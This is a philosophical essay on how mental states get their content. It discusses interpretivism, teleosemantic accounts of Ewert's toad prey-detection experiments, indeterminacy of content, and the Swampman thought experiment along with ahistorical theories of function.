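The detector does exactly the same things in Panama as it did in the United States, so the change in its content doesn't affect its behavior. The weight and size of the coin explain why it goes into state Q. Dretske used this as an objection to borrowed content. He argued that if a state's meaning depends on other people's purposes, that meaning is irrelevant to what the machine does with the state. He wanted a theory on which content "gets its hands on the steering wheel". The same conclusion seems hard to accept for people, since we think the walker takes a carrot to the hedge because she believes there is a horse there.

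Dennett replies that a purely physical description would miss real patterns. Two coin detectors may work on different principles, but if we know that both are for detecting quarters, we can predict that their owners will replace them if they accept too many slugs. We can also tell their purpose long before we know how they work. This seems right, but a detector's purpose explains why it is there and what will happen to it, not why it accepted a particular slug. To explain the carrot, we need something about the walker herself.

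Egan replies that the theory already provides the explanation without the gloss. The mechanism computes its function, and in the animal's normal surroundings sharp changes in brightness usually correspond to the boundaries of objects. Together these facts explain how the computation helps the animal see. Matthen, in *Representationalism Defended*, accepts her distinction between two kinds of content but not the low status she gives to one of them. He thinks the relationship between mathematical and cognitive content shows how a perceiver is connected to her environment.

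Orlandi presses the point about belief, arguing that when we say someone believes it is raining, we correctly pick out the causes of her taking an umbrella and not, say, the causes of her uncontrollable laughter. A realist can explain this by saying that she is related in the right way to a representation of rain. Egan does not deny regular connections between brain states and the world. In a comment on the *Symposium* about her book, she allows that there may be many relations between a brain state and Paris, some causal and some that are reasons for saying that the state represents Paris. She denies only that interpretation is a further relation of a special kind. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it first appears. Realists also face a version of the problem. Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* offers a theory of real contents, and in replying to his reviewers he lists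 Egan's complaint that contents of his sort would have no explanatory role.

Another objection is that without content nobody could find the mechanisms. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, describe how neuroscientists look for signals that correlate with something in the experiment, such as the onset of a cue. The researchers provisionally take a signal to represent that thing, then revise their view of both together. They may decide that the vehicle is spike timing and not spike rate, or a population of cells and not a single one. Mace and Roskies conclude that putting content outside the theory is only a verbal move. Egan agrees, in her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, that researchers have to look for such a variable. Elsewhere she says that we can use content to describe what we want to explain without the explanation itself being about content. That seems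 a fair answer, since something we need to find a mechanism need not be part of it. But it does mean that her vehicles are harder to separate from her gloss in practice than in theory.

### The interpreters' own thoughts

If we explain the detector's content by what people want or how they interpret it, we also have to explain what gives those wants and interpretations their content. Appealing to further interpreters would start a regress.

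The problem is awkward for Egan because she says that theorists choose a gloss to suit their purposes, and a purpose is itself a state about something. Her book claims that a computational theory "incurs no explanatory debt" by using content in this way (quoted by Mace and Roskies). This is reasonable, since a science meant to explain how minds represent things shouldn't begin by assuming that they do, and the mechanism's causal organisation does not depend on anyone's interests. But this defends the theory and not the gloss. If a textbook author prefers "edge" to "edgedow" because she wants to reach readers on Earth, we still need to explain what makes her desire about readers on Earth. Egan can reply that describing her desire this way is another gloss on a set of causes. But then saying that people choose glosses for a purpose is also only a useful description, and some readers will feel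 that the original question remains unanswered.

Lewis avoids the regress because his interpreter is only a way of dramatising the problem. He asks how the physical facts about Karl determine what Karl believes, not how anyone would find out. Karl would have his beliefs even if nobody else existed, so Lewis's interpretivism looks much less like a view on which content depends on an observer. Davidson's principle of charity does use the interpreter's own beliefs, but he never claimed to explain thought in terms of anything simpler. He held that creatures come to have thoughts by communicating with one another about a world they share, so there was no first interpreter. This will not satisfy someone who wants to know how content could arise in a world that had none.

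Dennett ends the regress with natural selection, which gave us our content without having any itself. But he also says that all attributions of biological function depend on our taking an interpretive stance towards nature. Natural selection is then supposed to explain how interpreters got their content, while interpreters are needed to say what it was selecting for. He could reply that the history of selection existed before anyone interpreted it and rules out most interpretations, even if it leaves more than one. A realist about selected functions can avoid the circle by denying that functions need interpreting, but she then has to show that an animal's evolutionary history determines a single target.

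## Targets set by natural selection in the toad

Anyone who thinks that selected functions need no interpreter has to show that an animal's evolutionary past favours one target over the other candidates. The common toad, *Bufo bufo*, is a good test case because biologists know in unusual detail what triggers its hunting. It will also hunt a moving piece of cardboard, which looks like a mistake.

Teleosemantic theories, which apply here, derive content from functions. On these theories, roughly, a state of the toad's brain means that a certain kind of thing is nearby if the mechanism behind it survived selection because it responded to things of that kind. One fact then settles both content and target, as in Dennett's treatment of the coin detector. But unlike the detector's deployment function, a selected function could be a source of original content. It requires a history of selection,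 which a toad assembled by chance would lack.

### Ewert's moving stripes

A toad that sees prey turns towards it, follows it, fixes its eyes on it, snaps, gulps and wipes its mouth. The neurobiologist Jörg-Peter Ewert used the turning response to measure what toads treat as prey. He put a toad in a glass cylinder, moved a black cardboard stripe around it against a white background, and counted how many times a minute the toad turned towards the stripe.

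Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo (L.) Visual System*, report results from 20 toads. The smallest stimulus was a square with 2.5 mm sides, which covers 2 degrees of the visual field at a distance of 70 mm. They stretched it in one direction to 2, 4, 8 and 10 times its length. A stripe was a "worm" if it moved in the direction of its long side and an "antiworm" if it moved at right angles to that side. Toads preferred the worms, and their response to antiworms fell steadily as the stripe got longer. Yet the longest worm and the longest antiworm were the same 25 mm by 2.5 mm shape, turned through 90 degrees.

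The formula D = (W − A) / (W + A) gives the strength of the preference at each length. W is the average response to the worm, and A is the average response to the antiworm. If toads turned 30 times a minute towards a worm and 10 times towards the matching antiworm, D would be 0.5. A value of 1 would mean that they responded only to the worm.

Ewert and his colleagues also compared the toads' behaviour with the firing of 89 single neurons from six classes, in the retina and in two brain regions that receive signals from it. For worms, the correlation between firing and turning was 0.9 in every class, so the worm results alone could not be used to identify which cells mattered. For antiworms, the correlation was 0.9 for a class called T5(2), in a midbrain region called the optic tectum, and between 0.2 and 0.8 for the other classes.

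Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* describes later recordings from freely moving toads. A worm made a T5(2) cell fire rapidly just before the toad turned, while an antiworm produced only one or two impulses and the toad sat still. After damage to the pretectal thalamus, which normally inhibits these cells, neither the cells nor the toads distinguished worms from antiworms. Electrically stimulating the layer that contains the cells made toads hunt with no prey in view. The firing of T5(2) cells is therefore a good candidate for the vehicle.

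Ewert thinks "prey detectors" is a better name for these cells than "worm detectors", since beetles, woodlice and millipedes also move along their long axis. But he counts a shape as prey to the extent that toads hunt it, so the cardboard worm counts too. Calling the cells prey detectors therefore doesn't settle whether a toad that snaps at cardboard is making a mistake.

### One response, several descriptions

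Philosophers usually discuss a frog and a fly instead, an example that goes back to a 1959 paper by Jerome Lettvin and colleagues on the frog's visual system. *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* (Bergman, 2021) uses a version in which a small dark object moves past, the frog goes into a certain internal state, and it shoots out its tongue. The object is usually a fly, but the frog will also snap at an airgun pellet.

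This frog is simpler than a real animal. Ewert's toads respond to the relation between an object's shape and its direction of movement, and he found this kind of selectivity weakest in water frogs. Still, the cardboard worm raises the same question as the pellet. The toad also has an advantage as an example, because young toads show this selectivity as soon as they leave the water, before they have caught any prey, so the cells did not get their function from individual learning.

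There are at least five candidates for what the state represents:

- a small moving thing (dark for the frog, wormlike for the toad)
- a prey animal
- a particular kind of prey, such as a fly
- food
- something that helps the animal to survive and reproduce

The cardboard worm fits only the first of these candidates. But in the ancestral habitat, small moving things were usually prey, prey was usually food, and food helped toads survive. The philosopher Karen Neander describes the candidates as links in a chain. The toad responds to moving things to catch prey, and it catches prey to eat. Ancestral toads would not have benefited if any link had been missing, so an explanation of why the mechanism spread can cite all of them.

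Martínez's *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* shows that candidate contents tie exactly, even when they don't cover exactly the same things. His example is an imaginary creature that eats orange, round things, most of which are peaches, but the reasoning also applies to toads. Suppose something moves past a toad on 200 occasions. Ninety are edible prey, ten are leaves that happen to move like worms, and the toad ignores the other hundred, which are neither prey nor wormlike. Each meal adds 5 units of fitness, and each wasted snap subtracts 1.

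| What happens | If the state detects prey | If the state detects wormlike things | Effect on fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 snaps at prey | hits | hits | +450 |
| 10 snaps at leaves | false alarms | hits | −10 |
| 100 things ignored | correct rejections | correct rejections | 0 |
| Total | | | +440 |

The total is the same either way because relabelling a snap does not change what the toad swallows. Martínez's general formula for the fitness that a mechanism contributes by detecting some property F is

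P(F)[P(on|F)w(on|F) + P(off|F)w(off|F)] + P(¬F)[P(on|¬F)w(on|¬F) + P(off|¬F)w(off|¬F)]

Here P is probability, w is the fitness value of an outcome, "on" and "off" are the states of the mechanism, and ¬F means that F is absent. The formula gives 0.45 × 5 − 0.05 × 1 = 2.2 units per occasion for prey and 0.5 × 4.4 = 2.2 for wormlike things. Counting leaves as hits lowers the average value of a hit but increases the number of hits. Selection depends on the overall contribution to fitness, so it cannot favour one description over the other.

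Selection favours a trait for some of its effects and not for others that merely accompany them. A heart makes a noise when it pumps, but the noise did not help anyone's ancestors to survive. This distinction excludes properties that played no part in the toad's survival, but it excludes none of the candidates here, because each played a part. The prey's movement set off the snap, and its nutrients fed the toad.

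Considering only recent selection does not help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes theories that do this, which explain why a penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight even though selection once favoured its ancestors' forelimbs for flying. But recent toads have also fed themselves by snapping at wormlike things, so recent selection leaves the same candidates.

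Selection excludes some candidates for what the toad's state represents. Fodor worried that "fly or pellet" would fit the frog's history as well as "fly", since every fly is a fly or a pellet. Millikan replied that pellets played no part in explaining how ancestral frogs succeeded. Likewise, cardboard played no part in explaining how ancestral toads succeeded. Selection therefore leaves the state's content much less open than a purely causal theory would, but it does not settle whether a toad that snaps at the cardboard is wrong.

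### What the toad needs and what it can detect

As with projection rules, Millikan chooses among the candidates by looking at the consumer of the signal. In the toad, T5(2) firing guides the movements that bring something into its mouth. Those movements helped ancestral toads when they brought in food, and once the food was in the mouth, its shape and direction of travel no longer mattered. Millikan concludes of the frog, "So the firing means frog food." By the same reasoning, the toad makes an error when it responds to cardboard.

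Millikan's approach also excludes some implausible candidates for what the firing represents, such as the pattern of light on the toad's retina that helped cause it. Artiga points out in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that, on this approach, we should take the signal as given and ask what else had to be true for the consumer to succeed. That success depended on what the toad caught, not on how the light had fallen on its eye.

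Success depends on many conditions, which is a problem for the view that a state represents everything its success required. Neander gives the example of a male hoverfly that chases females. Ancestral males left descendants only when the female was fertile and lived long enough to lay eggs. On this view, a male that chases an infertile female, or one that a bat is about to eat, misrepresents her. Similarly, the toad's state would have to represent food that is not poisonous and has no predator waiting beside it.

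David Papineau tries to avoid this by counting only what the consumer does without help from the rest of the body, such as catching insects. But Bergman doubts that this excludes "non-poisonous insect", because the frog has no other system for avoiding poisonous ones.

Millikan replies that the mechanism that produces the signal must be able to carry information about what the signal represents. A male hoverfly's eyes pick up nothing that distinguishes fertile females from infertile ones, so his state represents only a female. Martínez answers that the state carries information about fertility anyway. Suppose 60 per cent of the things that set off his detector are females, and 90 per cent of those females are fertile. When the detector fires, the chance that a fertile female is nearby is then 54 per cent, far higher than at a random moment. The correlation is not accidental, because stable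 biological causes keep most females fertile.

Millikan could say that once we know the male has seen a female, the firing does not make it any more likely that she is fertile. If we know only that he has seen a hoverfly, the firing does make it more likely that the hoverfly is female, but Martínez notes that it then makes a fertile female more likely too. The result of the test depends on what we already assume about the thing that flew past, and Millikan needs a reason to prefer one assumption.

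Paul Pietroski raises a different worry about Millikan's approach with a story about imaginary creatures called kimus. Kimus have a brain state that drives them up a hill to watch red sunsets. This happens to keep them away from their predators, which is why the trait spreads. Millikan's theory implies that the state represents the absence of predators, although the colour red triggers it. Pietroski thinks this misdescribes the kimus' minds.

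Neander would agree, because she thinks simple sensory states represent the features that a sensory system has the function of responding to. On her view, the toad's state represents something small and elongated moving in a certain way. The cardboard worm fits that description, so the toad represents it correctly even though the toad can't eat it. She argues that calling this an error would be strange when every part of the animal is working as it should. People often make mistakes while their brains work properly, but she attributes those mistakes to learning and inference, whereas the frog's response to small dark things is presumably innate.

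Neander's account still leaves room for misrepresentation. When Ewert's operated toads hunt an antiworm, the damaged system is responding to something it was not selected to respond to, and Neander can count that as an error. She can also explain why researchers studying how the toad's brain works pay so much attention to size, shape and movement. But her account makes it harder to say what went wrong when a healthy toad snaps at cardboard, because the toad detected exactly what it was supposed to detect. The failure came later, when the thing turned out not to be food.

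Neander's reasoning may also lead to contents that she does not want. A toad snaps at the front end of a black stripe moving on a white background, where a worm's head would be. If the stripe is white and the background black, the toad snaps at the back end and usually misses. Ewert explains that in both cases it aims at the place where the light has just dimmed. The toad is not malfunctioning, so by Neander's reasoning it might represent dimming and not the front of a moving object. The pattern on the retina is an even more immediate cause of the snapping. Neander has tried to exclude such causes as contents, but Bergman reports that several critics think her attempt fails.

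Ewert's work suggests one way to resist the conclusion that the toad represents only a pattern on its retina. In freely moving toads, the tectal cells responded to an object's actual size, whereas retinal cells responded to the angle it covered in the visual field. A small object nearby and a larger one further away can cover the same angle, so no single retinal size corresponds to what the tectal cells detect. But we could still say that the tectal cells' firing represents the combinations of image size and distance cues that cause it. We would need some reason to say that it represents the object instead.

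Shea offers such a reason in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, which starts from a task that the animal performs. A task is an outcome that a system reliably produces in varied circumstances and that has persisted because of its past benefits, for example through natural selection or learning. A state represents a condition if its correlation with that condition directly explains the system's success at the task. Suppose the toad's task is to obtain food. Its neural firing correlates with wormlike movement, but that helps only because wormlike things are usually food. The correlation with food explains the toad's success more directly, so firing in response to the cardboard is again a mistake.

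This works if we know how to describe the task. If the task were only to catch small moving things, a toad that seized the cardboard would have succeeded. Shea can reply that the behaviour persisted only because it brought in food, but the same reasoning takes us from food to harmless food, and then to whatever improved the toad's chances of reproducing. Bergman cites Shea among those who suggest we may have to accept some indeterminacy.

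### Using the links between candidates

Martínez thinks it is a mistake to pick one candidate and discard the rest. The mechanism could evolve only because something in the environment kept the properties that the animal could detect together with the properties that it needed. In his example, peaches are orange, round and nutritious, and each generation of peaches produces another with the same properties. Some philosophers of science identify natural kinds with clusters of properties that a common cause holds together in this way. Martínez proposes that the state represents the smallest such cluster that includes all the candidates. His creature's state therefore represents a peach, and an orange ball would fool it, just as a cardboard worm would fool the toad.

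Artiga objects that this procedure does not rule out the patterns of light on the retina, since they also occur together with prey. He also doubts that every represented property belongs to such a cluster, because an animal might represent redness, and red things may have little else in common.

Artiga's own proposal combines Millikan's consumer with Martínez's interest in how the candidate contents are related. We list the properties that explain the consumer's past success, and the content is the one that best explains why the others occur together. A mosquito is small, winged and nutritious because it is a mosquito, but being small does not make it a mosquito. If a dragonfly ate only mosquitoes, the state that guides its hunting would therefore represent a mosquito. Artiga holds that honeybees collecting water to cool the hive represent water, because being water explains why what they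 collect is liquid and cools as it evaporates. He applies the same idea to toads, and says that those that snap at pellets and cardboard falsely represent a fly.

This gives a reason for choosing a middle candidate over a low one like shape or a high one like fitness. But real dragonflies eat many insects, and Artiga accepts that their state then represents something like "a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper", which we can roughly translate as "a bug". Toads have a varied diet too, so their state would represent something like "a beetle or a woodlouse or a worm". If a new kind of edible grub that was not on this list spread into the toads' habitat, a toad that caught one would be making a mistake even though it got the food it needed. Artiga could avoid this by using a more general property, such as being an invertebrate, but then he would lose some of the precision that his proposal was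 meant to provide.

### Accepting several contents

All these proposals assume that the state has a single content, which a good theory should identify. Bergman, who defends indeterminacy realism, rejects that assumption for simple states like the toad's. He points out that philosophers disagree about which content a correct theory should assign, as well as how it should assign it. Those who want content to make sense of an animal's behaviour prefer "food", while those who want it to reflect what the animal can tell apart prefer "small moving thing". He thinks the best explanation of this stalemate is that the state has several contents.

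Disagreement alone is weak evidence that a question has no answer. Mathematicians have disagreed about conjectures that had an answer, but they agreed on what would count as a proof. Bergman's argument is stronger because the two sides here have no shared test, and each has identified something real. Selection favoured responding to small moving things, and it did so because responding to them brought in food. Nothing we want to explain about the toad seems to depend on which of these we call "content".

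Davidson's comparison with Fahrenheit and Celsius does not apply here, because Bergman holds that a full description of the toad's state must list all its contents.

In 2021 Bergman defended indeterminate content by comparing it with vagueness. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, but "bald" is still a useful word, and it clearly does not apply to someone with a full head of hair. Similarly, selection leaves a limited range of candidates for what the toad's state represents, from what the toad can detect to what it needs. Bergman imagines a talking frog that hears a sentence indeterminate between "there is a fly" and "there is a small dark moving thing", and the frog could still decide to snap after hearing it.

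He already saw that the comparison was imperfect, and in *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (2024) he largely gives it up. The range of acceptable meanings for "tall" has no sharp boundary, but the set of contents he assigns to a state does, because each content either meets the theory's conditions or does not. Giving a word several sets of meanings, such as {P, Q} and {Q, R}, would not blur the boundary, because a word that met the conditions for both sets would have the single set of contents {P, Q, R}.

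Bergman now suspects that Millikan has a better account of vagueness. On her view, "tall" has spread through the language because people have found it useful for things close enough to a certain kind, and how close they must be varies with the situation. The condition for using the word correctly is therefore itself vague, but the toad's state clearly meets several different conditions. Bergman concludes that vagueness does not support indeterminacy realism, though he thinks a separate case for it remains.

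That case rests on two criteria of adequacy, which he would apply to any theory of content. Theoretical adequacy requires a theory to account for how content sets a standard for correct representation and helps us make sense of behaviour and identify what a state indicates about the world. Extensional adequacy requires a theory to account for the contents that people actually attribute to representations.

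The toad's state can have several contents at once. Its response to the cardboard is correct as a representation of a wormlike thing but incorrect as a representation of food. "Food" better explains the snap, while "wormlike thing" more reliably describes what is there when the cells fire. This seems to conflict with the usual view that truth is all or nothing. Bergman replies that a simple state may be correct or incorrect without being true or false in the way that a sentence is. This is plausible for a toad, though he admits that how we attribute truth still needs some explaining.

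Bergman's view also helps explain why people attribute different contents to the same state. A biologist studying vision may say the toad detects a moving stripe, and one studying its diet may say it detects prey. Bergman borrows Egan's idea that such descriptions serve the describer's purposes, but he thinks the animal's history limits which ones are correct. It may not limit them enough, because in the simple version of teleosemantics he examines, the pattern of light on the retina is also a content, and hardly anyone thinks the toad represents that. He leaves open whether to accept this result or adopt a somewhat stricter theory.

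### How much determinacy a theory owes us

Artiga thinks we should prefer a theory that assigns a single content wherever science and common sense do. He warns that if we accept several contents for simple animals, we may have to accept them for many unconscious states in the human brain, which he thinks would conflict with our best theories in cognitive science. If Bergman is right about how researchers choose their descriptions, there is little real conflict, because a neuroscientist can call a cell a prey detector without claiming that every other description is wrong.

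In the toad's case, the theory only needs to exclude most contents and allow for error. An edible beetle fits all five candidate contents if the particular kind of prey named in one of them is a beetle, so a toad that snaps at the beetle is right. An operated toad that hunts an antiworm is wrong on every candidate. The cardboard worm fits some candidates but not others, like the model horse in the walker's case. The card's shape and movement explain why the toad turned, and the fact that card is not food explains why it stayed hungry. Neither explanation improves if we add that one candidate was the real content. That is a good reason to accept that the toad is neither simply right nor simply wrong about the card.

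The toad case also shows that an objective fact can leave a target unsettled. The toads' history happened whether or not anyone studies it. But a toad could not discover from that history that snapping at the cardboard was a mistake, and neither could a biologist, even with a complete record of every snap any toad ever made. The biologist would see from the record that wormlike things set off the snaps and that food kept the toads alive, so either could be the target. The tie between them therefore does not come from our ignorance of the past.

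Human beliefs seem to need more determinate content, and Bergman thinks they have it. A frog's state has a narrow range of causes and leads to much the same behaviour each time. By contrast, the walker can come to believe that a horse is behind the hedge by seeing it, hearing it or reading a sign, and she can use the belief to find a carrot, warn a friend or take another path. No single sight or sound explains the belief, nor does any one action determine what has to be true for it to be useful. But all these uses normally succeed if there is a horse there.

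Bergman supports this with an imaginary frog that learns to ignore small dark things after hearing the pop of an airgun. If its state represented small dark things, the frog would be getting worse at detecting them while getting better at feeding itself. It seems more natural to say that the state represented food and that the frog got better at recognising it. He admits this is not conclusive. Peter Schulte suggested to him that the state's content might change instead as the frog learns.

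Real toads do learn to ignore some things, but this learning gives us little reason to say that the toad's state represents food rather than wormlike things. Wang and Ewert, in *Configurational pattern discrimination in toads*, suggest that growing used to a repeated stimulus may stop a toad from approaching the same windblown leaf again and again. Repetition can have this effect without the toad ever finding out that the leaf is inedible.

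The argument has a gap even when applied to people. Martínez considers the belief that there was food in the Pinatubo volcano while it was erupting. Nobody could have used that belief to get a meal, and past successes with beliefs about food are compatible with more than one way of extending their meaning to such a case. Yet the content of the belief seems perfectly definite. Bergman is optimistic that teleosemantics can explain why, but he leaves the explanation for another occasion.

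## A duplicate with no history

The toad's evolutionary history narrows down what its brain states represent, even if several candidates remain. A theory that relies on such a history must also deal with creatures that have none. The best-known example is Swampman, whom Davidson invented in 1987.

Davidson imagines standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. His body breaks down into its elements, and by coincidence the tree turns into an exact physical copy of him. Nobody can tell the copy from Davidson as it leaves the swamp, greets his friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write articles about interpretation.

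Davidson thought that Swampman can't recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and can't mean "house" by that sound, because he never learned the word. Davidson did not see how Swampman could have any thoughts, though he allowed that Swampman might acquire some after dealing with the world for a while.

Davidson wanted to show that what people think depends partly on their past dealings with the world, and that they can still know their own thoughts without checking any evidence. He compared thoughts to sunburn. A burn is sunburn only if the sun caused it, but it is still a condition of the skin. He was not discussing natural selection.

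### The argument against selected functions

Later philosophers used the case against teleosemantics. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, calls Swampman by far the scariest threat to theories that ground content in past selection. The argument runs as follows:

1. Swampman behaves as Davidson did and has the same internal organisation.
2. Swampman has no history of selection, so none of his parts has a selected function.
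3. Therefore, either Swampman has no states with content, or content does not depend on selected functions.

The conclusion follows from the second premise alone, but the first premise makes it hard to accept that Swampman has no contentful states. *Swampman, Teleosemantics and Kind Essences* (Papineau 2022) describes the challenge as based on the thought that representation surely depends on a cognitive system's current structure, not its origin.

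The case also bears on what sets a system's targets. Suppose Swampman walks past the hedge, takes the cow for a horse, then sees the horns and changes his mind. He can check his beliefs in all the ways the walker can check hers, but he has none of her past. If a system's own standards are enough to set its targets, he was wrong about the cow, but if targets require a history of selection or learning, he was not wrong about anything.

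### Denying that Swampman thinks

Millikan described a similar double in 1984 and concluded that it would have no beliefs, hopes or fears. In *On Swampkinds*, she points out that Swampman lacks two kinds of history. He has never learned anything, which was Davidson's concern, and he has no ancestors, which was hers.

She takes seriously the possibility that the dispute is only about words. When a man thinks about his wife, he normally has an evolutionary past, a personal history with her, a suitably wired brain and a tendency to respond to her in particular. Swampman has the wiring and seems to have the tendency. If nothing important depended on the two histories he lacks, we could simply decide whether to call what he does "thinking".

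Millikan argues that Swampman's lack of history matters. Scientists generalise about groups she calls real kinds, whose members resemble each other for a reason, so we can learn about the others by studying a few. Humans are alike because their genes are copied from a common stock and selection weeds out harmful mutations. Davidson and Swampman are alike because they have the same physical constitution. Davidson therefore belongs to one real kind with other humans and another with Swampman, but the only real kind that includes both Swampman and the rest of us is "physical object". If accidents can produce swamp people, they can produce anything, and by changing one molecule at a time we could turn a swamp person into a starfish or the Eiffel Tower.

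We can still predict that Swampman will salivate, since humans generally do and he is a copy of one. Millikan accepts the prediction but says it follows logically from his being Davidson's copy, not from any empirical connection between Swampman and humans in general. She also thinks his brain works neither properly nor improperly, since thinking is no more its function than being an ingredient in soup is. She infers that he thinks neither truly nor falsely, and so does not think.

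Shea objects that this does not explain why content should depend on ancestry. Humans belong to a historical kind and Swampman does not, yet the same generalisations about falling apply to both. Millikan needs a reason to think that generalisations about belief are different. Such a reason is hard to give, because everyone agrees that Swampman would behave just as we would expect of someone with Davidson's beliefs.

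Her argument is more convincing for thoughts about particular people. She holds that only history can determine what a thought refers to, because a creature's dispositions do not even narrow it down. Suppose one of Davidson's friends has an identical twin. Swampman would greet either twin the same way, and he has met neither, so it is hard to see what could make his thought about one twin rather than the other. But the twin case gives much less reason to deny that he can think there is an animal behind the hedge.

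### Whether an imagined case can refute the theory

Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, argues that the Swampman case is "not even the start of an objection". He treats teleosemantics as a scientific reduction, like the claim that water is H2O. Imagining a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition does not refute that claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that most teleological theories are about the real nature of content in this sense. Our ability to recognise beliefs in everyday life does not make us experts on what beliefs are.

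Neander made a related point about species. Biologists define a species by descent, which excludes Swampman from *Homo sapiens*, and she thought philosophers should not change that definition. Millikan asks what depends on following the biologists. Not much seems to depend on it, because a creature could presumably think without being human.

According to Shea, Papineau admits that we could explain behaviour using properties that swamp creatures would share with us. Papineau thinks we probably would if there were many such creatures, but that we would gain nothing by doing so because there are none. Shea replies that if these explanations and historical ones work equally well for real animals, the absence of swamp creatures does not favour the historical ones.

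The comparison with water is also weak because water's composition explains how it behaves, but we don't need history to explain Swampman's behaviour. His present structure explains everything he does next, just as Davidson's would have. Rama (2024), in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, asks whether it is a mistake to explain present phenomena by evolutionary history, and argues that a theory of content must analyse the present properties that make a system intentional. Papineau gives a reason not to rely on intuitions about Swampman, but he still needs evidence that content is historical by nature.

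### Functions that begin with feedback

Shea's evidence is that content explains why behaviour succeeds or fails. He argues that a simple system's behaviour can't succeed or fail unless the system has some history, although a short history is enough.

He imagines that an earthquake in an engineer's workshop throws together a small machine. It moves along the workbench to a certain place, T, and returns there if pushed away. An internal register determines where it stops. A random event then changes the register, and the machine stops at a different place. We could say that it is failing to reach T or succeeding at something new, and no fact about the machine makes one description more correct than the other.

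Now suppose the machine has already recharged at a power source at T. Its visits to T help explain why it is still running and still disposed to go there. If the register then changes and the machine stops elsewhere, it has failed, and we can explain the failure by saying that it misrepresented its distance from the power source.

Shea makes the same point about two swamp monkeys. One reaches for grapes and eats them, while the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right. When they first appear, he says, neither is getting anything right or wrong. A little later, the first monkey's way of reaching has helped keep the monkey alive, and feedback has reinforced that way of reaching, which is not true of the second monkey.

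Comparing two systems makes the argument stronger than it would be with Swampman alone. We can easily say what Swampman gets wrong, because we know how Davidson's brain was supposed to work and can judge the copy by it. The second monkey is not a copy of a healthy animal, so we have no original to compare it with. The chess program that arose from copying errors raised the same difficulty, because a bug in it looked the same as a different game.

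Shea does not extend this conclusion to people. He allows that a swamp human might have genuine thoughts from the start, either because its cognition is more sophisticated or because it is conscious. This seems wise, because if a newly formed man reached to the right of every cup, his thirst and surprise would be some evidence that he had misjudged where the cups were. The machine on the workbench has no other states that could provide such evidence.

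Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, had already proposed that Swampman's states could come to have content, provided that the structures behind them persist for a reason that gives them functions. Proposals like this make relying on history much less of a problem, since Swampman's states could gain content before he has any descendants. But they leave open how many times the machine must recharge before stopping elsewhere is a mistake. Shea's view that functions build up piecemeal is reasonable, though it leaves unclear whether some early stops are mistakes. He also accepts that even after many recharges the machine's register might represent the location of a power source or just of somewhere worth reaching. As with the toad, the history does not determine which.

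Feedback from an animal's own survival also cannot support every function. Males of some spider species mate even though the female then eats them. Shea says natural selection gives an ordinary male's behaviour its function. A swamp spider would have no ancestors and would be eaten after its first mating. His account therefore seems to imply that the state guiding its approach could never be wrong about whether a female was ahead, although the same state in an ordinary spider could be wrong.

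### Functions based on present organisation

Other philosophers keep the idea that content depends on functions but try to explain functions without history. Hundertmark examines two detailed versions.

Timothy Schroeder derives functions from regulation. A regulatory system carries information about whether it has reached a goal state, and feeds information about its own condition back into itself to reduce the difference between its present state and the goal. A thing's function is whatever the system regulates it to do. On this view, a state in a toad's brain represents prey if the toad regulates it to occur when prey is present. The mechanism that produces the state must therefore be disposed to change it when it does not match the presence or absence of prey.

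According to Bence Nanay, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's inclusive fitness, roughly its success in passing on its genes directly or through relatives. Nanay applies this to the representations that guide actions, such as those of a cup's position, size and weight when someone reaches for it. A state represents the cup's position if carrying information about that position would contribute to fitness. For the information to contribute, some part of the brain must be disposed to use it to the organism's benefit.

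Both theories therefore require dispositions, and to tell whether something has one, we need to know which circumstances count. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film won't dissolve in water, but it is still soluble because it would dissolve under standard conditions. Armour, however, makes a knight less vulnerable rather than just hiding his vulnerability. So for each disposition, we have to decide which facts about the actual surroundings to hold fixed and which to replace with standard conditions.

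Hundertmark argues that either choice causes trouble. If an animal's actual body and surroundings count, the animal loses content too easily. Nothing would correct a person's visual states in a pitch-dark room, so Schroeder's theory would imply that those states represented nothing. Yet people can have visual hallucinations in the dark. Nanay's theory has a similar problem with an animal too badly injured to benefit from anything it does. The animal may still act, and Nanay thinks action requires the representations that his theory implies it has lost.

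If standard conditions count instead, the theory needs a definition of them. Hundertmark thinks that for a visual system they include working eyes, intact nerves and suitable light, because these belong to a body and environment in which everything works as designed. But biological design depends on past selection, so the theory becomes historical again and Swampman is still a problem. Garson argues more broadly, in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function*, that mainstream accounts presented as ahistorical refer to history implicitly, for example when they mention a species' natural habitat.

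A defender could reply that standard conditions don't have to come from design. Aluminium is superconductive because of how it behaves close to absolute zero, and we don't need to know its history to say so. Perhaps the standard conditions for vision are just the ones in which vision works. This is plausible for Swampman, whose eyes, brain and muscles fit together well.

It does not help with the monkey that reaches to the right. If the monkey wore prisms that shifted the image 15 degrees to the left, it would pick up every grape. Nothing in its present organisation makes life without prisms the standard condition, so we can't say that the monkey is defective rather than suited to unusual surroundings. Hundertmark's argument does not rule out an ahistorical account of standard conditions. But such an account would have to deal with cases like this, and the Swampman case doesn't show how,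 because Swampman has no defects.

### Being well explained as optimised

Abram Demski suggests another way to explain meaning without ancestry. Demski's forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* starts from the idea that something means what it has been optimised to reflect, which usually implies an optimiser, such as a person or natural selection. But Demski had earlier said that Swampman's thoughts could have meaning simply because "optimised to be accurate" describes them well, just as a desire to win explains a chess grandmaster's moves. James Diacoumis objected that this was no longer teleosemantics, because a past process of optimisation no longer constituted the content.

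In reply, Demski distinguishes historical optimisation, which requires an actual optimiser, from structural optimisation, which requires only that a thing's present structure is what we would predict if something had optimised it. Swampman has thoughts immediately on the structural version, and he might soon acquire some on the historical version, because his own brain would start to improve the accuracy of his thoughts as he looked around.

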